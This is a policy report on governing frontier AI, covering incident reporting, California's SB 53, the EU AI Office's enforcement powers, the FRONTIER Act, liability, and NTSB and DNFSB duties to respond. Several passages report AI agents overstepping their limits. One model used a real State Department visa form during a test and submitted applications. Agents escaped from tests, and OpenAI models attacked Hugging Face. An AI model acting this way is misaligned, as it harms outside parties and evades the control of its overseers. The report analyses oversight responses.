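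The task force's first case was a minor one involving an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the incident itself. The task force's leaders responded by publicly warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate fixes.

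Clayton later used the case to explain why the group was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The December dates cover the accord's controls, not the start of Michael's channel.

Reports made through this channel could also reach prosecutors directly. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that a Justice Department task force announced on 5 November organises criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Kupor has said the group will coordinate with law enforcement. Clayton said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", which is almost exactly how pilots saw the FAA in 1975. Developers will still report incidents that victims are likely to discover anyway, but they have less reason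 to volunteer near misses that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Intelligence officials as coordinators

Giving this work to intelligence officials makes sense because they can compare a company's report with secret information about foreign hackers, and Clayton is senior enough to get agencies to cooperate. After the visa incident, he told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. In December, officials and the companies also addressed fears about AI discoveries in cryptography by repeating the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Banks could not easily have reached that conclusion on their own.

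But they also have to take it largely on trust. Some secrecy is necessary, but officials who work with secrets every day have little reason to release what is safe to share. ASRS is useful because airlines, researchers and other pilots can read its reports with the names removed. An AI incident reporting system that classified every report would lose most of that benefit, and foreign testers such as AISI might never see the findings.

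The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps run the clearinghouse, but it also uses software flaws to spy on other countries, so it may prefer that nobody fixes a new flaw the clearinghouse learns about. The 2017 WannaCry attack showed the danger. It disrupted British hospitals and spread with tools that Microsoft said had been stolen from the NSA.

AI incident reports would attract thieves because they would describe weaknesses in the most capable models. In November 2026 an apparent cyberattack reached a system that Clayton's office and the CIA use to analyse public information. Officials said it exposed nothing classified, according to Business Standard's *Hackers reportedly breach US Air Force's flagship cloud computing platform*. An incident channel holding unclassified company reports would need better protection than that system had.

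Another weakness is that the June order's benchmark measures only hacking ability, although the accord and the science advisers' report also cover biological risks and the control of models. If Osprey gave thousands of patients subtly wrong medical advice, an intelligence official might reasonably decide that handling it was someone else's job, and no federal body is responsible for collecting such reports from every developer.

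A civilian body without enforcement powers could receive all the reports, publish what it learned with the details removed, and pass urgent threats to Clayton's office within hours. CAISI has suitable technical staff, but it could take on NASA's role only if the White House could not stop it from publishing and developers trusted it to keep their reports from prosecutors.

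## Writing the rules, enforcing them and assigning liability

Incident reports are of little use for enforcement unless someone has written rules that developers must follow and someone, possibly the same body, can punish breaches. In California, developers write their own detailed safety rules, one state office receives reports of failures, and the attorney general can sue. In the European Union, a single office can demand information, test a model and prepare the case for an order or a fine.

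### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, a state working group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about their own models, but it requires them to publish their plans and gives the state ways to check.

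Every frontier developer must report on each new model and on critical incidents. Large developers, those whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties to check its safeguards and protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

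A large developer must then follow its framework. If Northmoor promises to run a dangerous-capability test 300 times and runs it only 50 times, the attorney general can sue, but 50 runs may be enough if it promises only "appropriate testing". The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, and no California official can reject a framework because its standard is too low. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, but under the final version only the legislature can update them.

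Only large developers can be fined, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Northmoor earns $600 million a year, half of it from Osprey. Skipping two weeks of promised tests to launch early would bring in about $11.5 million, so it would still be profitable even if Northmoor were certain to pay a single $1 million penalty. A court might find several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the penalty, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for companies of this size.

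The attorney general also has to find out about a breach, and SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections or state testing, so the law relies partly on employees. A developer may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

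This protection is fairly strong but narrow. It probably does not cover an engineer who works on advertising and happens to see a falsified test result. A safety researcher who takes a concern to a private evaluator is probably not covered either, because evaluators are not on the list of protected recipients. Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI concerned that kind of contact, with METR.

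### The first year in California

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, *Trust but Verify*, judges SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence. It argues that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. Published frameworks and incident reports should help them write better rules later. By that standard, the law came at a good time. In the year after it passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases, risks that were largely hypothetical when legislators debated the bill.

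The same events showed gaps in the law, which did not require a report even on the attack on Hugging Face. The Carnegie study lists basic choices the state still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also urges California to build up its capacity for evaluation and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. So far the state has trusted companies more than it has verified their claims. A public framework lets outsiders see what Northmoor promised, but without an inspector or a whistleblower they cannot easily tell whether Northmoor kept the promise.

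From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports with the names removed. Very few reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to speak.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in creating an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, an established regulator, and in raising the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The attorney general still brings the cases. Illinois passed its own statute, SB 315, in 2026.

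### What the EU's AI Office can order

The EU AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". As passed in 2024, the act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a detailed, voluntary code of practice.

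The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Four articles of the act set out the Commission's main powers, which it can use one after another in a single case.

Suppose the office has doubts about Osprey. Under Article 91 it can require Northmoor to hand over its test records and any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" (European Commission, *Article 91*), in which it talks with Northmoor before making anything compulsory.

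If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the office run its own evaluation of Osprey. The office can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. Northmoor must then give access to the model through its ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, so the office does not need all the expertise in-house.

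Under Article 93, the Commission can then require Northmoor to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so the quality of the office's own tests matters a great deal. Northmoor could also offer commitments, such as checking its customers' identities, and the Commission could make them binding and close the matter.

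Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation or disobeying an order. Northmoor, with turnover of €600 million, could pay up to €18 million, and a company with turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

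### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the act but not these powers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start in August 2028.

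The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and treats the requests as the end of a grace period.

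On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that companies should get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

Its actions have been much milder. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests, and on 6 November it sent more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reasons that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave in Lisbon. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents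 there had been and which had happened in Europe.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Those proceedings could achieve less if the act covers only models already on the market, as some lawyers argue, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles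 over the act. The official's position is sensible as policy, because a company should not escape responsibility for a break-in by calling it research, but it is less certain that the wording of the act supports it.

### Whether the tester should also enforce

The best argument for the EU's design is that it can compel companies to provide access to their models. AISI lost early access to several models in September 2026 because the companies and the White House wanted to withhold them. A company that refused to give the AI Office access to a model sold in Europe could face a fine of 3% of its turnover. Before the powers began, Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

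But compulsory access may come later than voluntary access. AISI has often tested models before launch by agreement with developers. If the rules do not apply during testing, the AI Office cannot demand access to a model that its developer is still preparing for release. It probably could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 either, which Anthropic limited to American organisations. A law could require access a fixed number of days before a European release, although a developer could respond by releasing the model elsewhere first.

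A combined body should also be able to move quickly from a finding to an order. The people who tested Osprey can explain the result to the people drafting the order, without waiting for another agency to understand it or repeat the work. There is no evidence yet that this has made the AI Office fast. By early December, four months after it gained its powers, it had not issued an order to OpenAI or Anthropic over the escapes. The office began by requesting facts that only the companies had, which took time, and a separate enforcer would have had the same problem.

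Another likely cause is a staff shortage. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and AISI has more than twice that number of technical specialists. The Commission has invited bids from outside organisations to help with safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents. This is a reasonable way to get expertise quickly, but the same few dozen organisations also work with developers, so the Commission will need to check whom its contractors depend on.

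The main argument against combining the roles is that companies will be guarded with a tester that can fine them. Northmoor's engineers might tell AISI about a strange result over the phone, while every answer to the AI Office would go through lawyers. Draft procedural rules from October 2026 could make companies more cautious still, because a careless sentence could matter ten years later. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart this period, and the total could reach ten years.

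Virkkunen's complaint that the Commission lacks an overall picture is some evidence that companies are guarded, though not strong evidence, because she also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The public learned of some incidents from the companies' own announcements, so the threat of fines has not stopped all disclosure.

A combined body also has to judge its own work. Suppose the AI Office reports that Osprey gave dangerous laboratory help in 30 of 300 attempts, and Northmoor replies that the testers counted vague answers as successes. The office that designed the scoring would have to rule on the objection, and accepting it might mean dropping a case it had already announced. Northmoor could go to court, but judges are usually reluctant to overrule an expert body on a technical point.

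Separating roles within the office could reduce this problem. The testers and the lawyers who build cases could have different managers. Testers could fix their scoring rules before seeing any results, and outside experts could repeat a test before the Commission used it to justify a recall. Someone who had worked on neither the test nor the case could hear Northmoor's objections. The Commission already does something like this in competition cases, where a hearing officer outside the investigating team protects a company's right to reply. The office could also promise not to base a fine solely on a near miss that a company reported voluntarily, as the FAA does for many pilots. It would still be free to act on the danger.

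These measures would not protect the office from pressure higher up, because the same people would still make the final decisions, as they did after the Atomic Energy Commission's internal split. In the EU, the Commission decides on fines and orders, and Virkkunen is responsible for both European technological independence and enforcement against mostly American developers. She might be tempted to treat a European company more gently. Pressure from Washington works the other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and campaigners have urged the Commission to use its powers early, partly because they expect the first months to set the pattern for years.

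The case for giving a regulator its own testers is stronger than the case against it, provided that someone outside the testing team can review disputed results. California's attorney general, by contrast, has no state tests to defend but also has little independent knowledge of what a model can do.

### Why passing a test does not transfer responsibility

Fines punish a company for breaking a rule but do not compensate its victims, so a hospital that Osprey had attacked would usually have to sue Northmoor. In an American negligence case, the hospital would have to show that Northmoor owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. Courts have few precedents for applying these requirements to frontier models. Causation could be especially hard to prove if a criminal had deliberately misused Osprey.

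Northmoor could not normally end the case by showing that a government institute had tested the model and found nothing wrong. An institute tests a sample of the model's behaviour for a limited time, while the developer knows how it built the model, decides whether to release it and can add safeguards afterwards. If a test moved responsibility to the government, the developer would have less reason to prevent harm, even though it is best able to do so.

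The victims might also have nobody to sue. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), a fire on a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board, and the victims' families and the airline argued that federal officials had been negligent in certifying the aircraft. The US Supreme Court held that the government was immune because deciding how thoroughly to check a manufacturer's work was a policy choice. It also noted that the manufacturer, not the agency, had the duty to make sure the aircraft met safety standards.

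A test can still matter as evidence. Under Judge Learned Hand's account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This is close to the threshold for a halt, p × L > c, but applies to any precaution, not only a shutdown. A favourable test result could support Northmoor's claim that it reasonably believed p was low.

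In deciding how much a favourable result supported Northmoor, a court would probably want to know whether the institute had tested the released version of Osprey with the same tools, whether it had looked for the kind of harm that occurred and whether Northmoor had told it everything relevant. An unfavourable result could hurt Northmoor badly, because it would show that the company knew of the danger. This might tempt a company to avoid testing, unless courts treat the failure to test as careless in itself.

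A company that follows its industry's normal practice can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that could have received storm warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. By the same reasoning, a court could find that Northmoor was careless even if it had followed a typical safety framework.

Legislators can change these rules. US law on medical devices shows how the depth of a government review can affect liability. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed injured patients to sue over a device that regulators had cleared because it resembled an older one, a check that took about 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most state claims over a device that had gone through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours. The Court based both decisions on the wording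 of the statute and the requirements each process imposed, not on the hours of review. Even so, AISI's voluntary tests, which end without any approval, look much more like the lighter check in *Lohr*.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not need to prove negligence. Courts must consider safety requirements and any official recall when deciding whether a product was defective, so an order from the AI Office could help victims, though it would not itself compensate them.

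### How the FRONTIER Act divides the work

The FRONTIER Act would move the United States closer to California's design but would let a federal official write the rules. According to the bill's text on the U.S. House of Representatives site, the new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would fix one of SB 53's main weaknesses, because Northmoor could no longer satisfy the law with a vague promise. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so the law could not easily reach a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

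The under secretary could not sue anyone. That power would belong to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who opted in to receive reports. They could ask a court for an injunction as well as penalties, which rise with the seriousness of the breach:

- $10,000 a day for a large developer that runs a frontier model without registering
- up to $1 million per violation for breaking the rules on frameworks, audits, incident reports or independent assessment
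- up to $10 million per violation for defying an emergency order, with up to 10 years in prison for a person who does so wilfully.

For the two larger penalties, each day counts as a separate violation. If Northmoor skipped two weeks of promised tests, it could owe $14 million, more than the $11.5 million it gained by launching early. California's law does not say that penalties accumulate daily.

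Because the under secretary writes the rules and the attorney general brings the lawsuits, the under secretary cannot punish a company for disagreeing with a rule, and a court decides each case. But the attorney general's lawyers would need technical help from another department, and an attorney general who disliked the law could choose not to bring any cases. State attorneys general could also sue, which would guard against that. However, a state case would pause whenever the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore block the states' cases.

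The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections, which the federal bill lacks, would probably survive because they concern how employers treat their staff.

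Ordinary negligence claims against developers should survive too, because the bill preserves generally applicable state law and gives immunity only to licensed evaluators. A favourable assessment by an IVO would help a developer in court, but it would not settle a negligence claim. The bill's test is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while negligence depends on whether the developer should have taken another precaution. Suppose Osprey brings benefits of $10 billion and has an expected loss of $3 billion. It would pass the bill's test. But if checking customers' identities would cost $0.3 billion and reduce the expected loss to $1 billion, Northmoor could still be negligent for not doing it.

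Supporters of a single national standard say that differing state laws are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Most of those 131 laws also do not address catastrophic risks from frontier developers, so the $600 billion figure is of little use in estimating the cost of keeping SB 53.

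The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no federal statute yet overrides them.

Trahan has since changed her position on pre-emption. On 19 November she published an outline of a new version that would set a "federal floor", under which stricter state laws would survive and weaker ones would be pre-empted. By the end of the month she had not released the full text, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. A floor would let California experiment with tougher rules, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. For example,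 New York's maximum penalty of $3 million is higher than the bill's $1 million, but the bill's penalty grows every day.

### Who holds each task

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The last column describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which is not law.

| Task | UK | US federal practice | California | EU | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Parliament, which has passed no general AI law | President, through executive orders and a voluntary accord | Legislature; developers write their own frameworks | EU legislators, with a voluntary code of practice | Congress and the under secretary |
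| Test the model | Developer; AISI by agreement | Developer; CAISI and security agencies by agreement | Developer | Developer; AI Office can compel access | Developer; IVO for the largest companies |
| Judge the risk | Developer | Developer, sometimes under White House pressure | Developer | Developer first; Commission can overrule it | Developer, with an IVO's opinion for the largest companies |
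| Receive incident reports | No dedicated body | Super Intelligence Force, through a channel it is designing | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | Under secretary |
| Penalise a breach | Existing regulators, under general laws | Justice Department, under general laws | Attorney general, in court | Commission | US and participating state attorneys general, in court |
| Order a halt | No body with a specific AI power | Executive branch, as in June 2026 | No official under SB 53 | Commission | Commerce secretary |
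| Compensate victims | Developer, if a court finds it liable | Developer, mostly under state law | Developer, under general state law | Developer, under national and EU product liability law | Developer; IVOs are mostly immune |

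## Making officials answer a technical finding

In most of these arrangements, the people who test a model have no power to give orders, and the officials with that power may ignore the test. One remedy is to put the testers inside the regulator, as the EU has done. Another is a duty to respond, which legally requires an official or company to accept a finding or give reasons for rejecting it. The official can still refuse, but must do so in writing and by a set date. Two American safety boards, one for transport and one for nuclear weapons plants, have relied on such duties for decades.

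### How the NTSB gets an answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make anyone adopt them. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration. In 1974 Congress voted to make the NTSB independent, because investigators often have to criticise the department and cannot do that properly while they belong to it.

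The secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing. The answer must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, with a timetable for what it adopts and detailed reasons for what it refuses. The recommendation and the answer are both public. The 90-day rule does not cover recommendations to airlines, manufacturers or the Army.

Congress also barred the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the reports' wording. Courts still admit facts that the investigators collected, so victims lose only the board's opinion about the cause. AI evaluators could work under the same rule. A hospital suing Northmoor could tell the court how often Osprey had completed an attack in tests, but could not quote the evaluator's view of who was to blame.

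The NTSB has long reported that more than 80% of its recommendations are accepted. That is high for a body that cannot give orders, but a small change to a training course counts the same as new equipment for thousands of aircraft. The rate also doesn't measure how many years each change took.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA had placed the helicopter's route close to a runway's approach path.

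The FAA had ample warning data before the collision. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports that the NTSB counted more than 15,000 near misses between airliners and helicopters at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or more than 12 a day. The count included aircraft up to a nautical mile apart, so most were not close to colliding. But the FAA also had reports of more than 80 serious close calls, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said her board was the first to draw attention to them. Controllers at the airport had repeatedly raised concerns, and the FAA could not show that it had recently done its yearly review of helicopter routes.

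Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reported that the board released its final report on 17 February 2026. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists causes including the position of the route, the FAA's failure to review its routes and data, and its failure to act on recommendations about the risk of a collision near the airport. The board also blamed an overworked control tower, a helicopter crew that did not keep clear of the jet, and the Army's failure to ensure its pilots understood errors in their altimeters. One contributing factor was that the FAA had not carried out earlier NTSB recommendations, including one about equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft.

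The 90-day rule could not have prevented either of the FAA's main failures. The close-call reports stayed inside the FAA, and the NTSB does most of its work after accidents, so the secretary had received no recommendation about those reports. The NTSB had made a recommendation about the cockpit equipment, but the rule could only make the department explain its response, not carry out the recommendation.

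Officials moved much faster after the crash. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the conflicting runway, and the FAA did so within days. Because 67 people had died, officials did not need a 90-day deadline to make them act. Most AI findings will resemble the earlier close calls, because evaluators will be warning about something that has not happened yet.

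The final report made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. One is that the agency define "close encounter" objectively and publish a database of these encounters, which would let outsiders spot the next cluster without waiting for an accident.

### Advice to the owner of the nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is closer to what an AI evaluator would need, because it gives warnings before accidents. Congress created it in 1988 to watch over the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants and related waste sites. The secretary of energy both operates and regulates these sites (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). Congress had ended the same conflict of interest for commercial reactors in 1974.

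The board has about 110 staff for roughly 100 facilities, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a 2025 review by GAO, Congress's auditor. The board cannot write rules or impose penalties. Instead, the law requires the secretary to follow a series of steps, set out in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023).

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The board sends the secretary a draft, and the secretary may comment | 30 days, or longer if the board agrees |
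| The board publishes the final recommendation and invites public comments | 30 days for comments |
| The secretary publishes a reply accepting or rejecting it, in whole or in part | 45 days from publication; the board can add up to 45 more |
| If the secretary rejects any of it, the board reaffirms or revises it | No limit |
| The secretary makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports them to Congress | 30 days from the board's notice |
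| The secretary sends the board a plan for whatever the department accepted | 90 days, or 135 if the secretary explains the delay to Congress |
| The department completes the plan | One year, or a report to Congress explaining why not |

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it skips most of these steps and writes to the president as well as the secretary. The secretary advises the president, who decides and must promptly report the decision and the reasons to Congress. The law sets no deadline for the decision, which is surprising in a procedure meant for emergencies.

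For about 30 years the department rejected none of the board's recommendations, according to Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group. The first rejection came in September 2019. The board had warned that an accident at the Savannah River tritium plants in South Carolina could expose many people to radiation doses high enough to cause acute sickness or death. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 03*, the department replied that its emergency plans were adequate and already assumed a very unlikely worst case. It rejected the recommendation again in its final decision and published its reasoning in the Federal Register in June 2020.

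The duty to answer therefore did not change the decision, but it made the disagreement public, and the board could return to it. In 2023 the board asked for yearly reports on the department's progress in upgrading safety systems at the same plants.

A department can also accept a recommendation and leave the resulting work unfinished for years. The Department of Energy partly accepted a February 2020 recommendation on its nuclear safety rules. The board took almost a year to revise and reaffirm the recommendation, and the secretary's final decision came in October 2021, according to the department's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021). In July 2026 the department still owed the board work from the resulting plan.

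### How the duty stopped working

The president appoints the DNFSB's five members with the Senate's consent, and the board has not been full since 2017. In January 2025 the chair's term ended and the board fell below its quorum of three. In October another member's term ended, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). She was still the only member in July 2026 (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026).

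GAO explains that after a year without a quorum, the board can offer only non-binding advice. Its recommendations were never binding, so the change is that the secretary no longer has to answer them. A president can therefore end the duty to answer without repealing any law, by not nominating board members.

Congress had made this easier by accident. In 2019 it stopped most members from serving past the end of their terms, partly to remove people who were not cooperating with their colleagues, but finding replacements is slow. The newest member took office almost two years into a five-year term that had started while the seat was empty.

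The board's access to information also shrank. The department had tried to restrict it in 2018, and Congress responded by requiring "prompt and unfettered access". In a memo of 10 March 2026, the department told local managers not to give the board draft rules or internal deliberations, and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. The board reproduced the memo and disputed it in an April letter to the secretary (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

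The department reasonably argues that the board has no authority over non-nuclear buildings or weapons design. Its case for withholding drafts is weaker, because the law forbids the board to publish deliberative information it receives from the department. That rule would make little sense if the board had no right to receive such information.

The April letter received no reply, though one was requested within 30 days. Some department officials had blamed earlier missing replies on the lack of a quorum. In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote to Congress, listing eight explicit refusals in six months and calling the problems the worst in its history. For example, the board could not complete a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could reach a nuclear explosive. Later that month, it suspended publication of many of its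 routine safety reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). The dispute continued in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board had limited access to the Nevada site.

Three decades of cooperation suggest that a duty to respond can work when the department accepts the board's role, but the events of 2025 and 2026 show that the duty gives little protection otherwise. An AI evaluator would face the same danger if the officials who had to answer its findings also controlled its appointments or its access to models.

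### Europe's alerts and OpenAI's proposal

The EU AI Act lets outside scientists report a concern about a model but does not require officials to respond. Under Article 90, the panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission may then investigate, but Article 90 sets no deadline and does not require it to explain a decision to do nothing.

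Public accounts of the Commission's 2026 questions to OpenAI and Anthropic mention press coverage and the companies' own incident reports, but no alert from the panel. The article does not require alerts to be published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel has sent none or the Commission has received one and not acted on it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that the US put the duty to answer findings on the developer instead. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain responsible for the release decision. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

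Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, annotated the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that "mandatory" in the proposal comes close to meaning "advisory", and that publicity and the threat of lawsuits might be enough for most risks but cannot undo a catastrophe. She credits the design with avoiding a single government censor. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed the opposite, a system in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

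The deadline is the weakest part of OpenAI's plan. Suppose CAISI can test two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the legal limit is 45 days. Northmoor submits Osprey in the same week that four other developers submit models. CAISI finishes two evaluations on day 30 and would finish two more on day 60, so the other three models can go on sale on day 45 before their evaluations are finished. Developers do sometimes release models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 22 September 2026. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission at the deadline with a time-limited extension. In this example, 15 extra days would let CAISI finish four of the five evaluations.

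This plan would let OpenAI keep control of its own releases and would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could remove those laws years before CAISI is able to do the new work. Still, the plan would improve on current practice, because CAISI's findings would become public and a developer that ignored them would have to admit it. Its main flaw as a duty to respond is that it applies only to the developer, which profits from the release. No official would have to act, even if CAISI reported that a model was extremely dangerous.

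### What a usable duty needs

| | NTSB | DNFSB | EU alert | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A recommendation | A formal recommendation | The panel's suspicion of a risk | A finished CAISI evaluation |
| Who must answer | Secretary of transportation | Secretary of energy; the president decides on urgent threats | Nobody; the Commission may act | The developer |
| Deadline for the answer | 90 days | 45 days, or up to 90 | None in Article 90 | Not specified |
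| Reasons for refusing | Required | Required | Not required | The developer describes its response |
| Public record | Yes | Yes, except for classified information | Not required | Yes |

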